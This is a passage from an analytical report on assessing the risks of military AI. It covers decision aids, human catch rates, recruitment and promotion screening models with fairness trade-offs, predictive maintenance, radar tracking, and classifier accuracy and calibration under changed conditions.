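The model is equally accurate in every row. When reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the number of harmful events from a decision aid is much closer to that from a weapon that fires without approval than to that from the same aid under careful review. If engineers halved the error rate to 5%, careless review would still allow 20 harmful events, four times as many as careful review of the original model. With no review, the error rate would have to fall to 1% to match the five events in the first row.

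These numbers are invented, and the Pentagon's warning about software failure rates applies to the formula too. Distribution shift or tampering can make a measured error rate misleading, and the chance of harm is usually a guess. But some comparisons don't depend on either figure. In this example, careless review produces eight times as many harmful events as careful review whatever the error rate, if the other factors stay the same. This makes the formula more useful for comparing two ways of using a system than for predicting casualties. It still requires an accurate catch rate, which an assessor has to measure in realistic conditions and recheck in service.

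Suppose instead that software ranks 20,000 applicants for recruitment and wrongly puts 10% of them too low to get a call. If recruiters catch 20% of these mistakes, 1,600 people still lose their chance. The last factor is close to zero, so the formula gives almost no harmful events. Under MIL-STD-882E, the software would probably fall into category 5, with no safety testing. Neither result reflects the lost opportunities, so for this kind of application the assessor should leave out the last factor and report the number of people wrongly rejected.

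### What the formula leaves out

**Errors shared by every copy.** Five harmful events is an average, and the number could vary widely between operations. If 100 drones run the same model, they may all mistake the same type of ambulance for a military truck. Suppose the 100 errors in the example are all of this kind, and reviewers either recognise the pattern and catch every one or miss them all. If they recognise it in nine operations out of ten, the average catch rate is still 90%, but those nine operations would have no harmful events and the tenth would have 50. Human analysts make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one on the same day.

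**Speed.** The formula measures harmful events per output, not how quickly they happen. At a catch rate of 20%, there is one harmful event for every 25 outputs. Suppose investigators need two days to discover the problem and suspend the system. At 25 outputs a day, about two harmful events would occur in that time. At 500 a day, the system would produce all 1,000 outputs and cause all 40 harmful events. Faster work also gives reviewers less time per output, which may reduce the catch rate.

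The formula would score a drone's accidental border crossing as zero if it injured nobody, even if it provoked an armed response. The standard's definition of a mishap doesn't clearly cover such escalation either. Multiplying a tiny, unknown probability by the harm a war would do would give an unreliable number. It seems better to record escalation as a separate risk and identify the actions that could cause it.

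**Harm avoided.** People also attack the wrong targets without AI. If unaided analysts would have caused 60 harmful events among the same 1,000 targets, a system that causes 40 is an improvement. But this comparison can be misleading if the software increases the number of attacks. If the unaided analysts had time to nominate only 200 targets, they would have caused 12 harmful events at the same rate. The AI would then make each attack safer but more than triple the total number of harmful events, so an assessor needs both the rate and the total. The formula can't be used to decide whether the extra attacks justify the extra harm, which is a military, legal and moral question.

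### A fuller checklist

CNA's later and much broader checklist, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), collects 565 possible sources of risk from hundreds of documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. It phrases each one as a question and sorts the questions into 13 "dimensions". Although the study concerns autonomous systems, many of the questions also apply to decision aids, and one dimension is specifically for uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

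The dimensions have no scores, but an assessor can use them to test the assumptions behind a rating. The table matches all 13 to the parts of the rating where they seem most useful.

| Part of the rating | CNA's dimensions | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Test and evaluation adequacy; pre-operational audit logs | Whether tests reflected the complexity of real operations, and where the data and software came from |
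| Catch rate | Human-machine teaming; autonomy training and education; degree of autonomy | Whether people exercise judgement, understand the system, and can reduce its autonomy when conditions change |
| Chance of physical harm | Presence of persons and objects protected from the use of force; mission duration and geographic extent | Whether the system can recognise what it must not attack, and whether a longer or wider mission would invalidate the plan |
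| Shared errors and speed | Command and control; operational audit logs | Whether someone can shut down a misbehaving system, and whether records allow others to learn from the error |
| Harm avoided | Necessity of autonomy | Whether the military advantage, including any reduction in collateral damage, justifies the added risk |
| Harm that isn't physical | Civil and natural rights | Whether the system protects people's rights and its developers have looked for bias |
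| Responsibility | Continuity of legal accountability; standard semantics and concepts | Whether a human is always legally accountable, and whether developers and users mean the same things by the same terms |

Stumborg and colleagues want developers to turn the questions into contract requirements that the military can test, and commanders to use them as a checklist before an operation. The first use seems more realistic, because a commander planning a mission overnight won't answer 565 questions, though Stumborg and colleagues do expect users to tailor the list. Escalation has no dimension of its own, so an assessor should add one.

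The checklist is most useful when an answer changes an estimate. If a mission planned for open desert moves into a town, the assessor should use the questions about testing and geographic extent to revisit both the error rate and the chance of harm. If these rise to 20% and 75%, the expected number of harmful events per 1,000 outputs rises from 5 to 15, even if reviewers still catch 90% of the errors.

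## Assessing recruitment screening

MIL-STD-882E would probably not require safety testing for software that ranks applicants, yet the US military has tried such software at most stages of a career, from the first phone call to the selection of battalion commanders. The American examples are the best documented, though much of the public information comes from press releases and officials' remarks. US agencies must certify each year that they use certain commercial AI products, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, exempts the Defense Department.

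### Where the US military uses it

In 2024 the Army introduced Recruit 360, which reviews 30 million files of potential applicants so that recruiters can make fewer cold calls, according to Military Times' *Army enlists AI to identify prospective new recruits* (2024). The tool uses 1,700 variables to find people who have already shown an interest in joining, according to Federal News Network's *Army's new AI tool helps target qualified prospects*. The command that processes applicants also plans to use AI in medical prescreening, which can take up to two hours per person, according to DVIDS's *USMEPCOM Invests in AI to Aide Prescreen Process*. *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that answers recruiters' questions about policy and doesn't assess people.

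The Army has gone further with officers. In 2023 an algorithm replaced eight boards of senior officers who had read files by hand to decide whom to invite to compete for battalion command. McClure (2023) reports in *Army Human Resources Command uses machine learning algorithm to generate invitations* that producing the list took less than 18 hours instead of six to eight weeks. The invited officers still went through five days of assessments, and a panel of senior leaders drew up the final ranking.

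In October 2025 Army officials described a pilot that screens out uncompetitive sergeants early in the promotion process, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*. In April 2026 the Navy expanded a pilot that recommends sailors' next assignments. In May the Air Force disclosed that it was testing AI on preparatory work for promotion boards, according to MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*. Army and Air Force officials emphasise that humans still decide, but a board may never open a file the software has screened out.

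### What a screening model learns

The Army trained the command algorithm on about 300,000 old evaluations, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023). The inputs were a senior officer's written comments and two boxes in which superiors compared the officer being evaluated with others. The algorithm scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of a human reviewer's score.

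This is good evidence that the algorithm imitates the reviewers, but not that the reviewers chose the best commanders. The Army's team thought the algorithm was sometimes fairer than an unusually harsh reviewer. That is plausible, because a model trained on many people's scores tends to average out one person's harshness, but not a prejudice that most of them share.

A recruiting model could predict an outcome such as whether a recruit completes training, which would be more useful than predicting a reviewer's opinion. But nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people without a school diploma apply. Recruiters interview them and accept the 100 who seem most determined, and 85 of these complete training. A model trained on the recruits' files but not their interviews will estimate that 85% of applicants without a diploma succeed. If only half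 of the 900 rejected applicants would have completed training, the true figure is 535 out of 1,000, or about 54%, and the model will recommend far too many people who then drop out.

The distortion can also go the other way. If recruiters turned away everyone with a certain medical history, the model has no example of such a person succeeding and may reject them all too. Once the force relies on the model, new training data will come only from people the model helped to select, so collecting more data won't solve the problem.

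An accuracy figure alone doesn't show any of this. Newton and Masaitis tested a neural network for choosing candidates for Air Force Special Operations Command and reported 94% accuracy. If a command accepted only 6% of its candidates, a program that rejected everyone would also be 94% accurate. Newton and Masaitis see their model as an aid to initial sorting and warn against letting it make the decision, because such tools can spread bias.

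### RAND's method for the Air Force

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published a five-volume series called *Machine Learning in Air Force Human Resource Management*. The series vets each proposed project on its business value, technical feasibility and how complicated it would be to implement. The Air Force can then assemble a portfolio of projects.

The first test can count against a workable idea. Calkins, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System*, considered software that would recommend jobs to officers and officers to units. They concluded that most users might have too few options in a single assignment cycle to need personalised recommendations. They still favoured experiments, because the software could support a more flexible assignment system later.

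*Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model must be accurate, fair and explainable, and that the Air Force should publish acceptable limits for different uses. It recommends introducing the model gradually, starting with minor decisions or giving it little influence at first. This is sensible, provided that someone measures the results before the model is given more important decisions or more influence.

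RAND also built a prototype, described in *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (Schulker, Williams and colleagues, 2024), that used the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, as well as the scores that boards gave when choosing officers for further education. Simple linear models, which check whether key terms appear in a report and give each a weight, predicted about as well as deep learning, partly because the reports use constrained language. Anyone can inspect the weights in a linear model, so a developer who wants to use an opaque model for this job should have to show that it does better.

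RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* applied a safety framework to models for the same two kinds of board. Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, later extended the prototype to enlisted personnel. Their best models combined the reports with structured personnel data, and they recommended deploying the system for senior enlisted personnel and mid-ranking officers.

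These results have the same limitation as the Army's 96.4%, since a person predicted to be promoted may not do the higher job well. That matters less if the prototype is used only to highlight the most significant statements in a long record for the board to judge.

### Why a model can't be fair in every sense

Lewis takes four kinds of unfairness from Richard Berk of the University of Pennsylvania, who studied predictions about offenders. Applied to recruitment, they are:

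- **Outcome unfairness.** The model selects a smaller share of one group than of another.
- **Classification unfairness.** Among people who would succeed, or among people who would fail, the model misjudges one group more often.
- **Forecasting unfairness.** The model's predictions are less reliable for one group. For example, more of the people it selects from that group go on to fail.
- **Treatment unfairness.** The model handles the same facts differently for different groups, perhaps by requiring a higher score from one of them.

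Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply, and 80% of group A and 60% of group B would complete training. In each group, the model selects 80% of the people who would complete training, and 90% of those it selects do complete it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 800 | 600 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Suitable and selected | 640 | 480 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 71 | 53 |
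| Share of the whole group selected | 71% | 53% |
| Share of suitable applicants rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Share of selected applicants who fail | 10% | 10% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants selected | 36% | 13% |
| Share of rejected applicants who were suitable | 55% | 26% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is nearly three times as likely to get in as one from group B. Rejected applicants from group A also have a grievance, because more than half of them would have completed training. A developer could still present the two equal rows as proof of fairness.

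The 36% and 13% follow from the other figures:

**share of unsuitable applicants selected = (suitable ÷ unsuitable applicants) × share of suitable applicants selected × (failures ÷ successes among those selected)**

For group A this is 4 × 0.8 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.36. For group B it is 1.5 × 0.8 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.13. Only the first term differs between the groups. Whenever it does and the other two terms are equal, the results must differ too, unless the model never selects an unsuitable person.

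Correcting one measure makes another worse. To reduce the share of group A's unsuitable applicants who are selected from 36% to 13% while keeping a 90% success rate, recruiters would have to select only 30% of the group's suitable applicants and reject 560 of the 800. To select 711 people from group B, as they do from group A, they would have to accept at least 111 who would fail, so the success rate could not exceed 84%. Using different cutoffs for the two groups to do this would add treatment unfairness.

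Lewis writes that achieving one type of fairness necessarily reduces the others. This is slightly too strong, because the conflict in this example would disappear if both groups had the same completion rate. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023) say more cautiously in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* that it is generally impossible to satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. They identify three aims in Pentagon policy: careers free of discrimination, advancement on merit, and a force that represents the country. Representation is closest to equal outcomes, while merit depends more on accurate predictions. They ask the Pentagon to define its priorities precisely enough to express mathematically. If it doesn't, a developer will in effect choose those priorities when setting the cutoff.

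The completion rates also need checking. A force knows them only for people it accepted, and a lower rate may come from poor instruction or badly fitting equipment rather than from the recruits.

Cabreros and colleagues still don't think decisions by humans alone are better, because developers can audit and constrain a model. This advantage requires the force to keep the data needed for an audit. The Army left race and gender out of its command algorithm's training but retained them to check for bias. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the team, said women and minorities didn't have files as strong as those of white men. She couldn't say how much of the gap came from differences in the branches they served in.

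### How low the risk is

Haga and Dennis (2023), in *RAI Assurance for Personnel Related Capabilities*, say that personnel tools tend to carry low safety risk but raise concerns about privacy and disparate impact on marginalised groups. They are usually right about physical danger, but medical prescreening is an exception because a missed heart condition could kill a recruit in training.

The harm to a career depends on the stage at which screening happens. Someone Recruit 360 ranks too low may not get a call but can still visit a recruiting office, whereas an officer the command algorithm leaves out can lose that year's chance at command. One year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because their evaluations were worded differently, and staff had to add more than 30 people by hand. The Army didn't use officers' branches to train the 2023 version, but the wording of evaluations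 can still reveal them.

A missing individual is harder to notice than a missing branch. In 2023 the team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night, checked the list with the branches on Friday morning, and had it ready for the general by about 2 pm. The branches could nominate promising officers whom the algorithm had overlooked, a safeguard that works best for officers who already have someone looking out for them. Leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions.

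The command algorithm is therefore better classed as a decision aid, like a score that a recruiter uses to reject an applicant. An assessor who classes either as optimisation may never test for automation bias or measure how many mistakes reviewers catch.

US law specifies which records a promotion board may consider. MyBaseGuide argues that a passed-over candidate could challenge the result if AI had ranked or summarised the files beforehand without disclosure or clear authority. The Army has said it needs further authority from Congress before using its screening for officer promotions. Recruitment errors can also affect armed forces for decades, because they choose most of their senior leaders from people they recruited long before.

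### Civilian rules and the military exemption

The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI in hiring and promotion as high-risk. Developers and employers will have to meet requirements including those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

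Article 2 of the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A bank that uses a program to rank job applicants will therefore have duties that an army using the same program to choose soldiers will not. The exemption reflects the member states' responsibility for their own defence, so it isn't evidence that military hiring carries less risk. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, it may not cover a tool that a defence ministry uses for both soldiers and civilian clerks.

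Military assessors could borrow a test from American guidance for civilian federal hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) asks whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The output generally isn't a principal basis if an official examines the underlying record and reaches an independent conclusion. If officials merely ratify the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even though a human formally approved the decision.

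The rules for national security systems are less settled. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* explains that a Biden-era framework required extra scrutiny of high-impact uses. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. Neither set of rules would necessarily cover an ordinary personnel database.

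### Checks to require

1. **What the model predicts.** The developer should state whether the training answers are completed courses, board scores or recruiters' choices. If they are human judgements, close agreement with them doesn't prove that the selections are good.
2. **A simpler alternative.** The developer should test a simple model on the same cases and use a more complex one only if it is clearly better.
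3. **Evidence about rejected people.** A force can accept a small random sample of otherwise eligible applicants from just below the cutoff and follow them through training. This would be unsafe for medical screening and impractical for command posts. There, reviewers should read a random sample of rejected files without seeing the scores. If 5% of the rejections are mistakes, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.
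4. **Results for each group.** The assessor should ask for every row of the fairness table, broken down by branch as well as by race and sex. A senior official should decide in writing which kind of unfairness matters most, and how much is acceptable, before seeing the results.
5. **Independent review.** Officials should record reasons that come from the file itself, particularly when they reject someone. The assessor should check how long they spend on each file and how often they overrule the software.
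6. **A way to object.** Candidates should be able to correct their records and ask a person to reconsider. Software can't credit a course if the certificate is missing from the file.
7. **Legal authority.** The force's lawyers should confirm that the board may use the software's output and that candidates will know about it.
8. **Retesting.** The Army planned to retrain its command algorithm on each year's evaluations because the terms in them change. Each retrained version needs testing again, and so does an unchanged model if the force alters its evaluation forms or entry standards.

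## Assessing sensor, tracking and maintenance improvements

Predicting repairs and improving the tracking in an air defence system fit the optimisation category better than screening people does, because the software improves a forecast or a measurement and a person or another system decides how to use it. Lewis assigned both uses only the general risks of AI. This understates the risk of the tracking software, because a bad track can lead to a missile hitting an airliner, while a bad repair forecast usually wastes a part. The danger of an improvement depends on how its output is used, so an assessor has to trace the consequences of its errors.

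### Predicting part failures

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when data suggest that a part is about to fail, instead of waiting for it to break or servicing it on a fixed schedule. Sensors might record a gearbox's vibration and temperature, and software might then compare the readings with those from gearboxes that failed. Some of these programs use AI, while others apply simple rules.

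If the software wrongly predicts a failure, mechanics lose some hours and perhaps replace a good part. If it misses a real failure, the result depends on whether anyone would have inspected the part anyway. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) reports that the US armed services did not regularly replace parts because of a forecast, two decades after Pentagon policy first directed them to develop the technique. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps also did not regularly use forecasts to postpone scheduled work on any of their aircraft. This limited the savings but also the danger, because when a forecast only adds to the normal inspections, a missed fault leaves the crew about as safe as before.

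The danger grows when forecasts replace inspections. The Navy used predictive methods to adjust the maintenance intervals of parts on its H-1 helicopters, including main rotor gearboxes, and estimated that this avoided $100 million in costs over five years. If an adjustment lengthens the interval, a fault the software misses has more time to get worse, and a gearbox failure in flight can kill everyone on board.

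The services reported some successes to the GAO. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in its nose gearbox, which may have been only hours from failing, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy reported about 80% fewer incidents in which F/A-18 crews had problems such as lack of oxygen after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. But Army aviation officials said they lacked the data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness, and most of the services had no specific measures of whether it worked.

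As of January 2026, the GAO considered nine of its 16 recommendations complete, but six of the eight on metrics and monitoring were still open. The two completed metrics and monitoring recommendations were both the Navy's. A Pentagon watchdog blamed slow adoption partly on deficiencies in data and algorithms, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*.

An assessor should therefore ask what share of warnings mechanics confirmed on inspection, and what share of actual failures the software predicted in time. Many programmes may not have these figures. One airline claimed that more than 95% of its warnings were valid, but that figure leaves out failures that came without a warning. The assessor should also ask how often mechanics act on the forecasts, because the GAO found that maintenance staff were overburdened and sometimes reluctant to use them.

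### From a radar echo to a track

A radar receives echoes from aircraft, but also unwanted echoes from waves, hills and rain, which engineers call clutter. At each distance, a detector has to decide whether the echo contains only clutter and noise or a target as well. Older detectors use a statistical model of the clutter. Newer ones learn the difference from labelled echoes, which works better in complicated surroundings but makes their performance depend on the clutter in the training data.

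A detector that mistakes clutter for an aircraft passes a false detection to the next program. Filtering out a real aircraft does more lasting damage, because the later steps never receive its echo and the crew may see nothing.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to notice this decline in service. Crews rarely find out quickly which echoes came from targets, so they can't simply count the detector's errors. The paper shows that averaging the detector's own confidence and assuming, for example, that 90% confidence means 90% accuracy tends to overestimate performance once conditions have changed.

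Their alternative compares the overall mix of the detector's outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in the training data. A large difference suggests that the detector is getting worse. On measured radar data, this gave better estimates than the other methods they tried. It could mislead a crew in combat, though, because a large raid would raise the proportion of real targets and could make a detector that was working perfectly look as if it were failing.

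A tracker then joins the detections from successive sweeps. It predicts where each known aircraft should be next, looks for a detection near that point, and uses it to correct its estimate of the aircraft's course and speed. The tracker usually drops isolated false detections because no matching detection appears on the next sweep, but persistent clutter can still form a false track. When two aircraft cross, the tracker may also swap their labels, so that an airliner is labelled as a fighter and seems to have made a sudden turn.

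On a warship, other people and programs rely on that track. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps that lead to the use of a weapon. After setting up the sensors, the crew has to identify and classify an unknown contact, judge its intentions from its movements and intelligence, and choose a response. If the track wrongly shows the contact turning towards the ship, the crew could therefore take the turn as evidence of hostile intent.

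### What an improvement inherits

The same tracker could feed a missile system or a display on a training range. The code and error rate might be identical in both, but an error on the training range would at worst confuse the exercise.

The worst outcome of a tracking error is as severe as that of the system the tracker feeds, but its probability varies because other sensors and alert people can stop the error before it causes harm. Tracking isn't always more dangerous than maintenance. A maintenance forecast that leads to a cancelled inspection of a rotor gearbox can kill a crew, whereas the training-range tracker probably can't hurt anyone. CNA's category and descriptions such as "tracking software" are too broad to capture these differences.

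### How many alarms are real

Classification software gives each detected object a name, such as "truck", "tanker" or "missile launcher". As in the earlier example of 10 hostile aircraft among 1,010, most of its alarms can be false when real threats are rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

**(hostile share × detection rate) ÷ (hostile share × detection rate + harmless share × false alarm rate)**

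Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 (1 in 200) are hostile. It detects 95% of the hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Case | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 47.5 | 199 | 19% |
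| False alarm rate halved to 1% | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| Every hostile object detected | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| False alarm rate of 10% in unfamiliar conditions | 47.5 | 995 | 5% |
| 1 object in 20 is hostile | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| Second, independent check with the original error rates | 45 | 4 | 92% |

Halving the false alarms raises the credibility of an alarm far more than perfect detection does. Perfect detection would still find two or three more hostile objects, which might matter more to a ship under missile attack. The better choice depends on who or what receives the alarms. An analyst with plenty of time would waste an afternoon on 199 false alarms, but a weapon that fires without approval could attack 199 harmless objects.

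The 92% figure for the second check holds only if its errors are independent of the first classifier's. If both checks run the same model on similar pictures, many of the 199 false alarms could pass both. Requiring both checks to agree also raises the number of missed hostile objects from 2.5 to about 5.

Developers often test classifiers on sets with a much larger share of hostile objects than an operator will see. If half the objects were hostile, about 98% of this classifier's alarms would be real. The assessor should recalculate the last column using the detection and false alarm rates from such a test and a realistic share of hostile objects.

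### Recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions

The best-known military example of a classifier failing in new conditions dates from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports what Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, said about an experimental target recognition program. The program was trained on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time but its confidence was 90%, a failure Simpson blamed on the training data.

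Military Times later described this as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test of an experimental program. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it isn't clear which change lowered the accuracy. Defense One also gives no sample size. The experiment illustrates the problem well but is poor evidence of how common it is.

One cause of recognition errors is a difference in viewing angle between the training data and new images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground by day or night and through cloud. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, accuracy averaged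 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Accuracy fell even further when the scenery changed. A network trained in two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in other places. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the backgrounds alone. It still identified 75.6% of the missing vehicles correctly in the familiar scenes and 6.9% elsewhere. The original network had probably learned to recognise the backgrounds as well as the vehicles. This explains only part of the failure, because removing the background raised accuracy in new places to just 30.8%.

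Shaya's images came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset intended to be larger and more varied than the older standard one. More data can help, but it has to cover the places and viewing angles that people will use the model for.

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on some types of object. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images from one radar satellite and tested them on much sharper images from another (*Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*). One classifier was right 64.5% of the time, but it recognised nearly all the cargo ships and not a single tanker or fishing vessel. A program that answered "cargo" every time would have got the same score. The classifier would be useless to a navy trying to keep fishing boats off a list of suspicious vessels.

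Camouflage is a harder case because someone is trying to cause the error. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on ordinary photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. On a standard 100-point measure of how well a detector finds, locates and names objects, it scored 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for vehicles under real foliage, netting and other camouflage. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was naming them. The types included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90. For many European armies, confusing those two could lead to friendly fire, but the score doesn't penalise that mistake more heavily than confusing two enemy vehicles.

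Researchers also design camouflage patterns to defeat AI detection. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing significantly reduced detection by several models of the kind that drones use. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found that patterns on vehicles kept working in different places, weather and seasons, although the test simulated these conditions by editing the backgrounds of photos. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because an enemy will look for the conditions in which the model does worst.

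These are research models, often trained on small or public datasets, so their scores don't estimate how well systems in service perform. But the weakness extends beyond a few experiments. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that models often do worse when the angle, the target's configuration or the sensor changes. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which introduces a newer radar model, acknowledges that its experiments don't establish robustness across different sensors.

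### Confident mistakes

Poor accuracy is less dangerous when the model's confidence also falls, because people can then check the doubtful cases. But an ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among the types it was trained on, so it may label a new type as one of them.

Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of ship out of the training data. They measured how well each model's confidence separated the unknown ships from the known ones, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. For tankers in the sharper images, the best of six models scored 42.5, so the models tended to be more confident about the unknown ships. A different measure, based on how far an image lies from the training examples, scored 87.9 on those tankers but only 48 on tankers in the other set of images. An assessor can't assume that a warning for unfamiliar objects will work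 on one sensor because it worked on another.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) explains that a high-confidence mistake is worse than a low-confidence one because other systems may pass it on without review. Suppose a force sends outputs below 80% confidence to an analyst and the rest straight to a weapon's operator. If the model gives 1,000 outputs at 90% confidence and only 250 are right, even an excellent analyst will catch none of the 750 mistakes, because all of them go straight to the operator.

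### Tests to ask for

**Accuracy by condition.** The assessor should ask for detection and false alarm rates for each sensor, viewing angle, terrain, weather condition and type of object the force expects to meet, including camouflaged objects. For maintenance software, the conditions would include the aircraft model, the climate and the age of the part.

Each test condition needs enough examples. If a test spreads 50 hostile objects evenly over five conditions, a model that detects 80% of such objects on average would still find all ten in a given condition about 11% of the time. Simulated images can fill some gaps in training, but they can't replace testing on real images, because models trained on simulated radar images don't generalise well to real measurements, according to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025).

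The assessor should also keep some locations secret until the final test. Developers who repeatedly adjust a model to suit one test environment can make it worse elsewhere without noticing, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Their example is a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe.

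Some failures are predictable enough that operators can guard against them in use, without improving the model. A radar operator normally knows the angle from which an image was taken, so Shaya suggests comparing it with the closest angle among the reference images of each candidate vehicle and sending the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

To check whether a system's confidence matches its results, the tester should group outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group are correct. About 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence should be correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), which Britain's defence laboratory helped to pay for, covers the many ways to turn this comparison into a score.

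A model's confidence has to be compared with its accuracy separately for each condition. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time by day and 65% by night, and always reports 80% confidence. Over equal numbers of day and night images, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but a crew relying on that confidence during a night patrol would trust the model far too much.

Each update to a system should have a new safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An update can undermine the existing safety case even if it raises the average score. In one of Stein and colleagues' experiments, adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 but lowered the score for one type, multi-spectral camouflage, from 75.4 to 70.9. That drop may be partly due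 to chance, since results varied between training runs.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage, and none reached an overall score of 30%. Some of the low scores came from harmless disagreements, such as whether the box around a tank should include its gun barrel. Further training on civilian drone footage produced a clearer trade-off, raising one leading model's score on aerial views from 18.7% to 25.8% but lowering its score on ground views from 29.7% to 21.9%.

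Shaya's results are the most worrying for anyone who updates a target library gradually. In one experiment, the network correctly identified 22.4% of vehicles seen from an angle 45 degrees away from its training images. Shaya then added training images from the new angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types, without increasing the total number of images per type. Accuracy on those 30 types rose to 68.6%, but accuracy on the other ten fell to 9%, mostly because the network misclassified them as one of the updated types. The average over all 40 types would still have more than doubled, to about 54%.

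The new safety case has to cover the whole system, because a better model can cause problems in the steps after it. If an updated classifier generally reports higher confidence, fewer cases will fall below an unchanged 80% threshold and go to the analyst. Developers can replay recorded sensor data through the entire chain, from the first detection to the operator's screen or the weapon's command, and compare the results with those from the old version. If the results get worse under any condition, the force should set a new limit on use for that condition or keep the old model.

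## Assessing decision aids

Replaying recorded data through a classifier shows how often the software is right. This is not enough to assess a decision aid, because its users can accept its mistakes or reject its correct outputs. The assessor has to test the software and its users together, under realistic time pressure.

### How a decision aid fails when a human decides

| Failure | Example | What to measure |
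|---|---|---|
| Users believe a wrong output | An analyst accepts a fuel truck labelled as a missile launcher | Share of wrong outputs that users accept |
| Users ignore a right output | A crew expecting an attack disregards a correct track | Share of right outputs that users reject |
| The display hides doubt | A map marks a building as a barracks but doesn't show that the information is ten years old | Whether users can tell well-supported outputs from weak ones |
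| The aid leaves out options | A planning tool offers three ways to attack and no way to wait | What experienced planners would have added |
| Users have no time to check | An analyst receives 200 recommendations in an hour | Catch rate at the expected workload |

The familiar form of automation bias is believing a wrong output. Another is the error of omission, in which the user does nothing because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

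The formula for harmful events covers only errors that begin with the system, so it leaves out cases such as a crew ignoring correct data and shooting down an airliner. An assessor should therefore record both the catch rate and how often users reject correct outputs.

### Information misread and information unused

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf.

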